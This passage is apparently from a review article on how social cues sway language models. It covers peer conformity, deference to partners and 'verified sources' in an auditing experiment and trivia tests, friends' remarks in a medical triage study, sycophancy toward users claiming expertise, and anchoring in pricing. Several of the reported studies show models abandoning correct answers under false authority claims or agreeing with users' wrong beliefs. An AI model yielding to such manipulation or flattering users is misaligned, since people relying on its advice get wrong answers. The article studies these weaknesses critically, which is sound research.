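Measured this way, help and harm are almost equal. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and Qu added two smaller Qwen models and used each model's most tempting wrong answer, while Qu and colleagues chose wrong answers at random. But more tempting wrong answers should increase the harm, so they can't explain why harm doesn't clearly exceed help. The claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

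The averages also combine very different models. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers when they were all wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were all right. Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates differed by about 20 points.

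Following the group improves a model's accuracy only if the group is right often enough. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and revises at the average rates that Qu and colleagues found, a unanimous group that is wrong lowers its accuracy by 0.6 × 62.9, or about 38 points, and a unanimous group that is right raises it by 0.4 × 51.5, or about 21 points. If the group's accuracy is the same on questions the model gets right and wrong, following it raises accuracy once the group is right more than about 65% of the time. This estimate ignores any correct answers that the model abandons even when its peers agree with it. Many conformity tests include only wrong peers, so any model that follows its peers will score badly on them.

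Peers usually give reasons along with their opinions. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make a final decision after reading the answers and arguments of five others. They secretly instructed zero to five of these peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The deciding models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

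Most of the models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply once three of the five peers argued for the wrong answer. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy dropped below 10% when all five did. Five honest peers left accuracy about the same as when the model decided alone, or raised it slightly. The peers were copies of the deciding model and probably made many of the same mistakes, so they could correct few of its errors. The drop in accuracy with misleading peers doesn't show that the models were merely following the majority, because three plausible arguments are also more evidence than one.

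### Votes that others can see

All of these experiments except the hiring test used questions with correct answers, where another person's opinion can serve as information. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used questions without correct answers to look for normative influence, the pressure to meet others' expectations.

In an experiment published in April, a model plays one of 20 people at a meeting who vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigns the model a private preference for one fruit and states that some of the other people prefer the other fruit. It also states whether the ballot is anonymous or visible to the whole group. The researchers collected 120 votes for each condition and averaged over both assigned preferences, so that a general liking for apples would not affect the result.

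When four peers disagreed with them, four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) voted with the peers more often if the ballot carried their names. Llama 3.1 70B did so every time on the named ballot. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, hardly responded to the named ballot. But it conformed substantially more when told that the vote would affect a later evaluation of its performance, and it also conformed more when told that the group would keep working together. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

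In a separate condition that tested informational influence, models were told that the peers had seen the room and knew the color of its walls. This increased conformity in every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

Naming the ballot gives no information about which fruit would look better, so a model that treated its peers' opinions purely as evidence would vote the same way whether or not the ballot was named. The change in votes counts against Wang's argument that any influence on a model must be informational. It also seems to conflict with what Shapira and colleagues found, which was that the audience made little difference. The tasks may explain the conflict, because Shapira and colleagues used questions with correct answers, while the choice of fruit leaves little to consider except the other people.

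The models may also have been role-playing. The prompt describes a person at a meeting, and many people would give way over a fruit bowl if their colleagues could see the vote. A model that predicts what such a person would do can produce this result without any wish for approval. Bito and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B under the two kinds of influence and suggest that the mechanisms differ. That would be stronger evidence than the votes, but they describe the analysis as still in progress. Under either explanation, an airline that shows a model's recommendation to the whole hiring panel has a practical reason to test for the effect.

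### Do the newest models still follow a group?

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (October 2026) tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced the line lengths that Asch asked people to compare with sentences that have a missing word, because filling in a word is as natural for a language model as judging a length is for a person.

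Each model first filled in the blank 100 times, and the researchers counted any word it gave at least five times as preferred. Another model then generated suitable words that the tested model had never given, some close in meaning to its favorite and some far from it. Finally, the tested model chose among four options, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the less popular of the two words being compared.

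When the model chose between two of its preferred words, a single participant raised the share of the less popular one by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. When it chose between its favorite and a word it had never given, the effect depended on how close the two words were in meaning. Ten participants added 30 points for a close word, 24 for one at a medium distance and none for a distant one. The effect grew mostly up to five participants, and going from five to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

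For two preferred words and ten participants, the shift ranged across models from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model shifted by more than 2 points towards a word far in meaning.

The group may have had some influence even where no shift towards distant words appeared, because any cue changes close decisions more easily than clear ones. If ten participants raise the share of a preferred word from 30% to 79%, they multiply its odds by almost nine. The same multiplication would raise a word with a 0.1% chance to just under 1%, a change that 100 trials would rarely reveal. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this.

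Following the group in this test isn't clearly a mistake, because several words fit each blank and other people's choices are reasonable evidence of which one sounds natural. The experiment also covers only ten sentences. It has no control that shows the word without a source, so the shift may come partly from seeing the word again. Still, it shows that the reported choice of a single stranger can move the newest models, at least between answers they already treat as acceptable.

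GPT-4o gave up even clear favorites when eight colleagues disagreed, while the newer models didn't. This may reflect progress, but the tasks are too different to be sure. GPT-4o was making hiring decisions, which involve judgment about a job, and none of the candidates was an obviously absurd choice.

Direct evidence shows that a group's opinion changes close decisions in models of late 2026. The high no-source rate and the finding that help and harm were nearly equal come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. The effect of a visible vote extends to GPT-5.1, but only when more than the visible ballot was at stake. Current models differ too much for one figure to describe them.

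### Friends and relatives in a medical triage test

People mention their friends' opinions when they describe their symptoms, even though a friend has less standing than a colleague on a hiring panel or the peers and outside reviewers in Wang's auditor experiment. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these remarks change the medical advice given by ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. They ran the test in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched the product.

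Doctors wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, a remark by someone else, and an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. Each detail had two levels, giving 16 combinations for each of the 60 cases, or 960 prompts. Every combination occurs equally often in this factorial design, so the researchers can separate the effect of the remark from those of the other details. ChatGPT Health answered each prompt once, in a new conversation.

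The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct level beforehand. Half of the cases were clear, with one correct level, and half were borderline, with two adjacent acceptable levels.

In the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The remark therefore made a shift four times as likely, an increase of 10 percentage points. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which readers could easily mistake for the ratio of these two rates. The simple odds ratio from the pooled counts is (32/208) / (8/232), or about 4.5. The paper's figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a given case.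 If most cases never shift and a few shift easily, the effect within a case is larger than the pooled effect.

Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported that the AI was almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms after such a remark. That confuses odds with probability and also gets the direction wrong, since only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Some of the remarks were falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying that it's nothing serious, while others were false alarms, and the published tests combine the two. The shifts would split roughly evenly if the model followed both kinds of remark, but also if the remarks merely made its advice less stable. The paper's abstract adds to the confusion by describing the remarks only as minimizing symptoms.

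Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The extra text probably doesn't explain the shifts. The sentence about an obstacle to care also lengthened the prompt, but it raised the rate of shifts only from 7.1% to 9.6%, which could be chance. Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out important differences.

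In the clear cases, there was no sign that remarks made the advice more dangerous. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, for patients who needed to see a doctor within 48 hours, the model recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 17.9% of responses without a remark and 13.4% of those with one, a difference that could easily be chance. In his reply to the journal's referees, Ramaswamy attributes this to strong clinical signals, which leave little room for a remark to matter. The remarks therefore don't explain the study's most alarming result, that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergency responses. That result comes from just two conditions, mostly an asthma attack.

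OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. These objections apply more to the overall error rate than to the effect of the remark, since the prompts with and without it had the same artificial format. Still, a follow-up question about the symptoms might reduce the weight of a friend's opinion, and this test couldn't detect that.

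Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made a related criticism in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They argue that forcing a model to choose between four letters causes many of the errors. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five other models. On their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

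They also ran the original prompts for the two emergencies, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, in all 16 combinations on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the diabetes case, and its answers varied most when the remark was present. Both cases are clear emergencies, so a bystander's opinion may affect some models even when the correct answer isn't in doubt. Two cases are too few to establish this, and a proper test would need several answers to each prompt and separate results for reassuring and alarming remarks.

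## Whose authority do models defer to?

Wang tested how models acting as auditors respond when a superior, or someone else, disputes their estimate without giving a reason. Unlike a friend, who has no say over a patient's treatment, the partner in charge of an audit can ask a junior colleague to reconsider a number.

### The auditor experiment

The model plays a senior associate, a mid-level auditor, checking the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. It estimates a reserve, the money a company sets aside for expected losses such as customers' unpaid bills. In one case, management recorded a reserve of $850,000, while the audit team expected between $1.9 and $2.0 million. The model reads management's explanation for the difference, which comes with three supporting documents in half of the trials, and gives its own estimate.

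A second message then tells the model that someone has reviewed the estimate, thinks it is too high or too low, and asks the model to reconsider. It adds that no further information is available. The person is the engagement partner (who runs the audit), a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who is conducting an external quality review, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

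The neutral control is a message thanking the model and asking it to confirm or revise its estimate, which shows how much a second request alone changes the estimate. Another version adds a career inducement, in which the partner mentions that the model is the front runner for promotion, or the CFO mentions that the company is hiring and likes the model's work. Wang's filler control replaces the inducement with a sentence of similar length about something unimportant, such as a meeting moving to Thursday.

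The experiment covered twelve settings, where a setting is one model at one level of reasoning. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Each setting produced 36 first estimates. Wang tested every message after each estimate, using a separate run for each message, which gave 9,050 usable trials.

The cases have no correct answer, so Wang measured how far each estimate moved, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the midpoint of the team's expectation. In the example, the gap is $1.1 million, so a 10-point move is $110,000. The table gives the average change for seven of the settings. Each cell shows the response to "too high" first, then the response to "too low." Positive numbers are moves towards a larger reserve.

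| | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
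| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

In nine of the twelve settings, the partner's objection moved the average estimate significantly more than the neutral control did. The peer's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. Correcting for the number of settings lowers these counts to eight for the partner, three for the peer and six for the reviewer.

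The CFO had much less influence. A company that wants to report higher profits would prefer a smaller reserve. But when the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet did not lower it in any of 252 trials. Haiku lowered it in about a third of its trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

Rank had a large effect on Sonnet. The model almost ignored the peer, but it changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called the estimate too high and in every trial when the partner called it too low. In Opus and most of the GPT-6 settings, the partner's effect was not clearly larger than the peer's.

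The messages are nearly identical apart from the speaker, but it is hard to tell which feature of the speaker matters. Wang added the outside reviewer to test whether models simply defer to members of their own firm. The reviewer did not have significantly less influence than the peer in any setting, so Wang concludes that models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. But this reviewer's job is to check the audit, which gives the reviewer's objection an authority that the peer's lacks. The CFO differs from the other three speakers in profession as well as motive.

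Gemma's behavior suggests that an adviser's motives affect how much it defers. With reasoning on, it raised its estimate in all 36 trials when the CFO called it too low, but almost never lowered it when the CFO called it too high. People are more believable when they argue against their own interest than when they argue for it, so a model that discounts motivated advice would respond like this. Under Wang's benchmark, though, Gemma should have ignored the CFO in both cases.

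The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards larger reserves, whoever objected, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma also moved towards smaller ones. Wang calls this one-way pattern conservative. When these models changed their figures in response to an objection, they usually returned to the audit team's expectation and seldom went past it. An unsupported objection could therefore undo a concession the model had made because of the documents. In all six of Wang's cases, management's figure was lower than the team's, so moving towards a larger reserve always meant siding with the team. Cases where management had set aside too much would show whether these models favor caution or their own team's number.

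### Promotions and job offers

The career inducement, a hint of promotion, made models yield less to the partner. In Sonnet, the partner's objection moved the estimate 25 points in the partner's direction on average, but only 10 points with the filler sentence and 2 with the inducement. Across all twelve settings, the inducement reduced this movement by 5.8 points compared with the filler. It also made models 41 percentage points more likely to raise the matter with a manager or partner before deciding.

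In their written reasons, the models often called the CFO's hint about a job a threat to the auditor's independence, as the profession's ethical code does. Opus called it a threat to independence every time, but never described the partner's hint about promotion that way.

Some of the reduction may come from praise, because both hints compliment the model. Wang's first filler for the partner said the working papers were in good order, and this compliment reduced yielding even without an inducement. The inducement made a significant difference in only four settings when compared with that filler, down from seven with the neutral filler. The increases in escalation and in warnings about independence are better evidence that the models recognized the offers as inducements.

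Wang contrasts these results with a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort, in which human auditors gave in to a superior but not to pressure from peers. However, Wang tested no people, and the auditors in the earlier study learned what their peers considered normal instead of hearing one of them object.

### Deference to sources and agreement with users

A reference source has a reputation for being right but, unlike a partner, no authority over the auditor's work. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models defer to such a source by adding a note to trivia questions. The note said that, according to "the verified source," a particular wrong answer was correct. Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had gotten right without the note. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, abandoned only 0.6%.

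The researchers then kept the question and the wrong answer fixed in the five open-weight models and changed only how the note described its source. Hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers, and notes that mentioned verified sources changed the most. In Gemma 4 26B, the share of wrong answers was about 13% after a hedged suggestion, 21% after an assertive one, and 66% or more when the note mentioned a verified source. Since every note named the same answer, seeing that answer can't explain the increase. By contrast, in the small models that Hu and Qu tested, attributing the answer to an expert panel added 13 points to the effect of an unattributed answer.

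Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the wrong answer, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure." For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the verified source's endorsement raised the share of wrong answers by 79 percentage points, and the user's raised it by 21. The figures were 80 and 1 for Grok 4.20, and 35 and −3 for GPT-5.4. The two effects were much closer in size for Qwen3.5 27B and the two OLMo models.

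This comparison changes more than the speaker, because "verified" implies that somebody checked the answer, while "pretty sure" expresses some doubt. A later test on three open models fixed this by first identifying the speaker, either a verified expert source or the user, and then quoting the same claim. The gap between source and user was smaller than when a single sentence contained both the attribution and the claim: 20 points instead of 35 in Qwen3.5, 50 instead of 87 in GPT-OSS, and 34 instead of 59 in OLMo 3.1. So the speaker matters even when the claim is identical, but the wording changes the size of the effect.

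The researchers examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to find out whether the two kinds of deference have separate causes inside a model. They averaged the difference between activations with and without a source's endorsement to get a "source direction," and found a "user direction" the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often models followed the wrong answer.

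| | Source direction removed: source's claim | Source direction removed: user's claim | User direction removed: source's claim | User direction removed: user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −70 | −17 | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −78 | +8 | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −64 | −37 | 0 | −34 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place. This is a reason to test deference to users and deference to sources separately, because training a model not to flatter its users may do little to stop it from repeating a false claim from a web page with a self-applied "verified" label. But in OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The result for a fourth model, OLMo 2, was unclear because removing a direction associated with its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources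 as much as removing the source direction did.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much language models defer to human experts, friends and other language models. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other models had all given the same answer. That answer was correct in a randomly chosen half of cases.

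The models followed the wrong advice of nine experts on 36.5% of the reading questions, and that of nine other models on 16.0%. The rates for experts and other models were 39.0% and 15.5% on reasoning questions, and 63.9% and 38.7% on moral judgment. Friends had about the same influence as other models. Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so the advice of other models added little to the errors they would have made anyway.

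In a second experiment, a person and another model gave the tested models conflicting answers. When the person was an expert, they changed their original answers on only 7% of the reading questions, but 91% of those changes were towards the expert. When the person was a friend, 40% of the changes were towards the friend. The tested models therefore deferred to other models less than to experts but slightly more than to friends. The four models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may defer differently.

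For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure how far the probabilities moved. On the reading questions, when nine experts contradicted the correct answer, the log-odds shifted towards the experts' answer by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine models and 2.31 for nine friends. Bayes' rule would justify the shift of 7.97 if the experts judged independently and each was right about 71% of the time, since 9 × ln(0.71 / 0.29) is about 8. The equivalent accuracies are 60% for the models and 56% for the friends, and none of the three is unreasonable. But if all nine experts had relied on the same textbook, which the prompt doesn't rule out, they would count as one source, and that source would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to justify the same shift.

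### Does it matter if the user claims to be an expert?

Findings on expertise appear to conflict. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced student of the subject changed each model's sycophancy rate by at most 4.4%. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a strong effect of expertise. For example, endorsements from board-certified physicians moved models further than those from medical students.

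Most of the conflict arises because the experiments varied different people's expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* varied the user's own expertise, while *Who Endorsed It?* varied the rank of a third party who endorsed the answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested both on the same 42,000 factual questions with 14 open-weight models. Average accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. When the user instead attributed a wrong answer to an expert in the field, accuracy was 16 points lower than when the user gave no opinion.

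The terminology adds to the confusion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes one of its tests as being about the user's perceived expertise, but in the prompt, "the attending physician" believes in a different answer. A model could easily take the physician to be someone other than the user.

Seo and colleagues suggest another reason for the conflict. Earlier studies often used debatable questions, such as who was the father of physics, while theirs used questions with a single verifiable answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third-party expert had a large effect on the same factual questions. The wording may matter more. Their expert users say "I think the answer is X," while the third-party expert "said" it. Confidence was one of the strongest influences in their study, so "I think" may have offset the claim to expertise.

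Expertise may also have had little room to increase agreement in *When Truth Is Overridden*, because a plain opinion from the user was already enough to sway the models. They agreed with 63.7% of wrong beliefs on average, and the most compliant model agreed with 95.1%.

A better experiment would compare "I am an expert and I am sure" with "I asked an expert, who is sure." If the difference remained with such similar wording, it would be hard to defend as a response to evidence, because anyone can make either claim.

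### Is deference to experts a bias?

Deferring to an expert is sometimes correct, so the size of an expert's influence doesn't by itself show a bias. Kumar and Chopra gave their verified source wrong answers without telling the models, but a verified source is usually worth following. Bajaj and Tiganj made their experts right only half of the time, also without telling the models. Both experiments show that a false claim of expertise can mislead a model, which matters to anyone worried about manipulation, but they don't show that the model gave the claim too much weight.

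Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and told them that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. Some prompts also stated how reliable that source was. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong option after answering correctly without the cue.

| | "A subject expert" | Source right 90% of the time | Right 50% | Right 20% |
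|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 58.6% | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

Qwen3 clearly erred by giving a source that is right 20% of the time as much weight as one that is right 90% of the time. Claude and Gemma did respond to the accuracy figures. All four models followed the expert whose accuracy wasn't stated more often than the source with 90% accuracy, though the difference was clearest in Claude. This would be consistent only if they were treating a subject expert as right more than 90% of the time.

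A model can also defer too little. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a cue, so a source with 90% accuracy should probably have changed many more than 10% of the model's correct answers, unless the model was very confident in them. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure the models' confidence, so they describe their results as a measure of instability, not of excessive trust.

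Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by estimating each answer's probability with and without a hint, from up to 500 repeated answers. Suppose a source picks the correct one of four options with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Bayes' rule then requires the log-odds of the option it names to shift by

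ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

however confident the model was beforehand. The shift is zero for a source that is right 25% of the time, which is chance, and negative for anything worse. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved substantially towards the named option even when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

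The same models also responded to hints from unlikely advisers. When the prompt said "My dog thinks the answer is" a certain option, the log-odds of that option rose by at least 2 on average, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 71% of the time. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44. The response to the dog might be reasonable, because people who say this may be jokingly giving their own opinion, but that explanation doesn't apply to the malicious actor. These models have only about two billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

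Another approach is to ask whether deference makes the answers better. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A second assistant then disagreed with the model's answer. If a model is initially right with probability *a*, abandons correct answers at rate *h* and corrects wrong ones at rate *b*, its accuracy changes by

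(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

In one test, the second assistant was presented as a specialist and also gave a short argument. GPT-4o mini's initial accuracy was 91.8%. It then corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. The corrections added 5.7 percentage points to its accuracy and the abandoned answers removed 25.4, for a net loss of 19.7.

This calculation shows why a model that is usually right has to be very selective about changing its answers. But the second assistant always contradicted the model, so on yes-or-no questions it was right only when the model was wrong, which was 8.2% of the time here. A real specialist would mostly have agreed with the model, and any disagreement would have been stronger evidence that the model was wrong. The net loss therefore overstates the harm of deferring to real specialists.

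Tang and Lin avoid this problem by comparing an anonymous assistant with a specialist who gives the same argument. Calling the assistant a specialist raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models from 2024 and 2025, and by 2.0 points on average in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. These effects are much smaller than those in the trivia experiments, perhaps because the models were given the relevant evidence.

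How much weight an expert deserves also depends on the model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that a source with the same reliability could improve a model's answers on topics the model knew little about and worsen them on topics it knew well. A rule such as "always trust specialists" was not best for any of the nine.

Wang's auditor experiment doesn't specify how reliable the partner is, but under its professional benchmark the models were wrong to defer to the partner without a new reason, however experienced the partner is. An airline could adopt a similar rule for its hiring panel, or tell the model how often the colleague's past choices turned out well.

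Models can learn to use such figures. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples in which the right response depended on both the source's stated reliability and the model's initial confidence. The trained model followed the reliability figure rather than the source's prestige, and the more confident it was at first, the more reliable a source had to be to change its answer. The results for Qwen3 32B show that an airline can't assume a model without this training will do the same. The airline would have to vary the colleague's stated record to check whether the model takes it into account.

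## How strongly do anchors, defaults and arbitrary suggestions pull?

An arbitrary number can influence people's estimates. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw 10. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the number an anchor.

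An anchor is a social cue when someone proposes it, such as a colleague who suggests a salary for a new pilot. The number on the wheel isn't a social cue because it reflects no one's opinion. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied proposed anchors in simulated price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* and found less anchoring in models built for extended reasoning. A proposed number can influence a model both as a number and as somebody's opinion, so a tester needs to vary the number and its source separately.

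Language models respond to anchors too. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers after high and low hints, and the answer was higher after the high hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeated the question about African countries with the original numbers, but excluded the results from its averages because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the famous experiment.

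### The anchoring index

The anchoring index measures the size of the effect. It is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors.

Suppose a model proposes a pilot's starting salary of $118,000 when a colleague suggests $100,000, and $133,000 when the colleague suggests $150,000. The estimates differ by $15,000 and the anchors by $50,000, so the index is 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

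*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a typical human anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the models it tested scored in or above that range. Large models scored lower, and reasoning models scored lowest.

### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) gave models 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said an unrelated random number generator had produced the anchor, and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. Another version attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

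The answers ranged widely in size, so Jhang calculated the index from logarithms:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

If the true answer is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 660 after the high anchor and 540 after the low one has an index of ln(660/540) / ln(900/400), or about 0.25. Jhang also measured source selectivity, the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number.

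The table shows the average indices with 95% confidence intervals. The column on known answers comes from a pilot with ten other questions, in which the models gave 20 estimates without an anchor.

| | Answers already known | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
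| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3 8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost ignored random numbers but moved nearly halfway toward numbers from a source presented as reliable, which gives them selectivity scores of 0.46 and 0.47, respectively. This difference is sensible because a reliable source is usually worth following, although this one was always wrong.

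The results for the two open-weight models are too noisy to interpret because each model answered each version of a question only once, and a model that is guessing can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. One such error changes the index for that question by 2.8. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates at a time and averaged them, which narrowed the intervals. GPT-OSS then had an index of 0.20 for random numbers (interval 0.03 to 0.42), so random numbers probably influence it somewhat.

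### A suggested price and the person who suggests it

In business, anchors usually come from people connected to the decision. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The prompt listed the production cost ($12), the target profit margin and competitors' prices, which ranged from $40 to $95 in the same category. Without a suggested price, Haiku's median price was $65 and GPT-5.4 Mini's was $58.

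The researchers then added one sentence, such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price." They used eight prices, from $10 to $1,000, and seven sources, and ran each combination 300 times. Varying the price while keeping the source fixed shows the effect of the number, and varying the source at a fixed price shows the effect of authority.

The table gives the anchoring index for each source, calculated from the average price changes the paper reports. The anchors are about 20% above and below each model's usual price, at $78 and $52 for Haiku, and $70 and $47 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

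| Source of the suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| An intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| A consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The user's manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Even an intern's suggestion had about half as much effect as McKinsey's on Haiku and almost two-thirds as much on GPT-5.4 Mini. The experiment can't show how much the number alone would influence the models, because every version implies that someone thought about the price. A version with a randomly generated price, like Jhang's, would show this.

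A suggestion of $47 lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's average price by $0.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey. These figures fit poorly with Cohen and Hage-Youssef's conclusion that the source affects GPT-5.4 Mini's price mainly when the suggestion matches its usual price. Suggesting the usual price, $58, also raised the average by $1.42 to $6.07, depending on the source. The added sentence therefore had some effect apart from pulling the price towards the anchor, and a control with a filler sentence would help to explain it.

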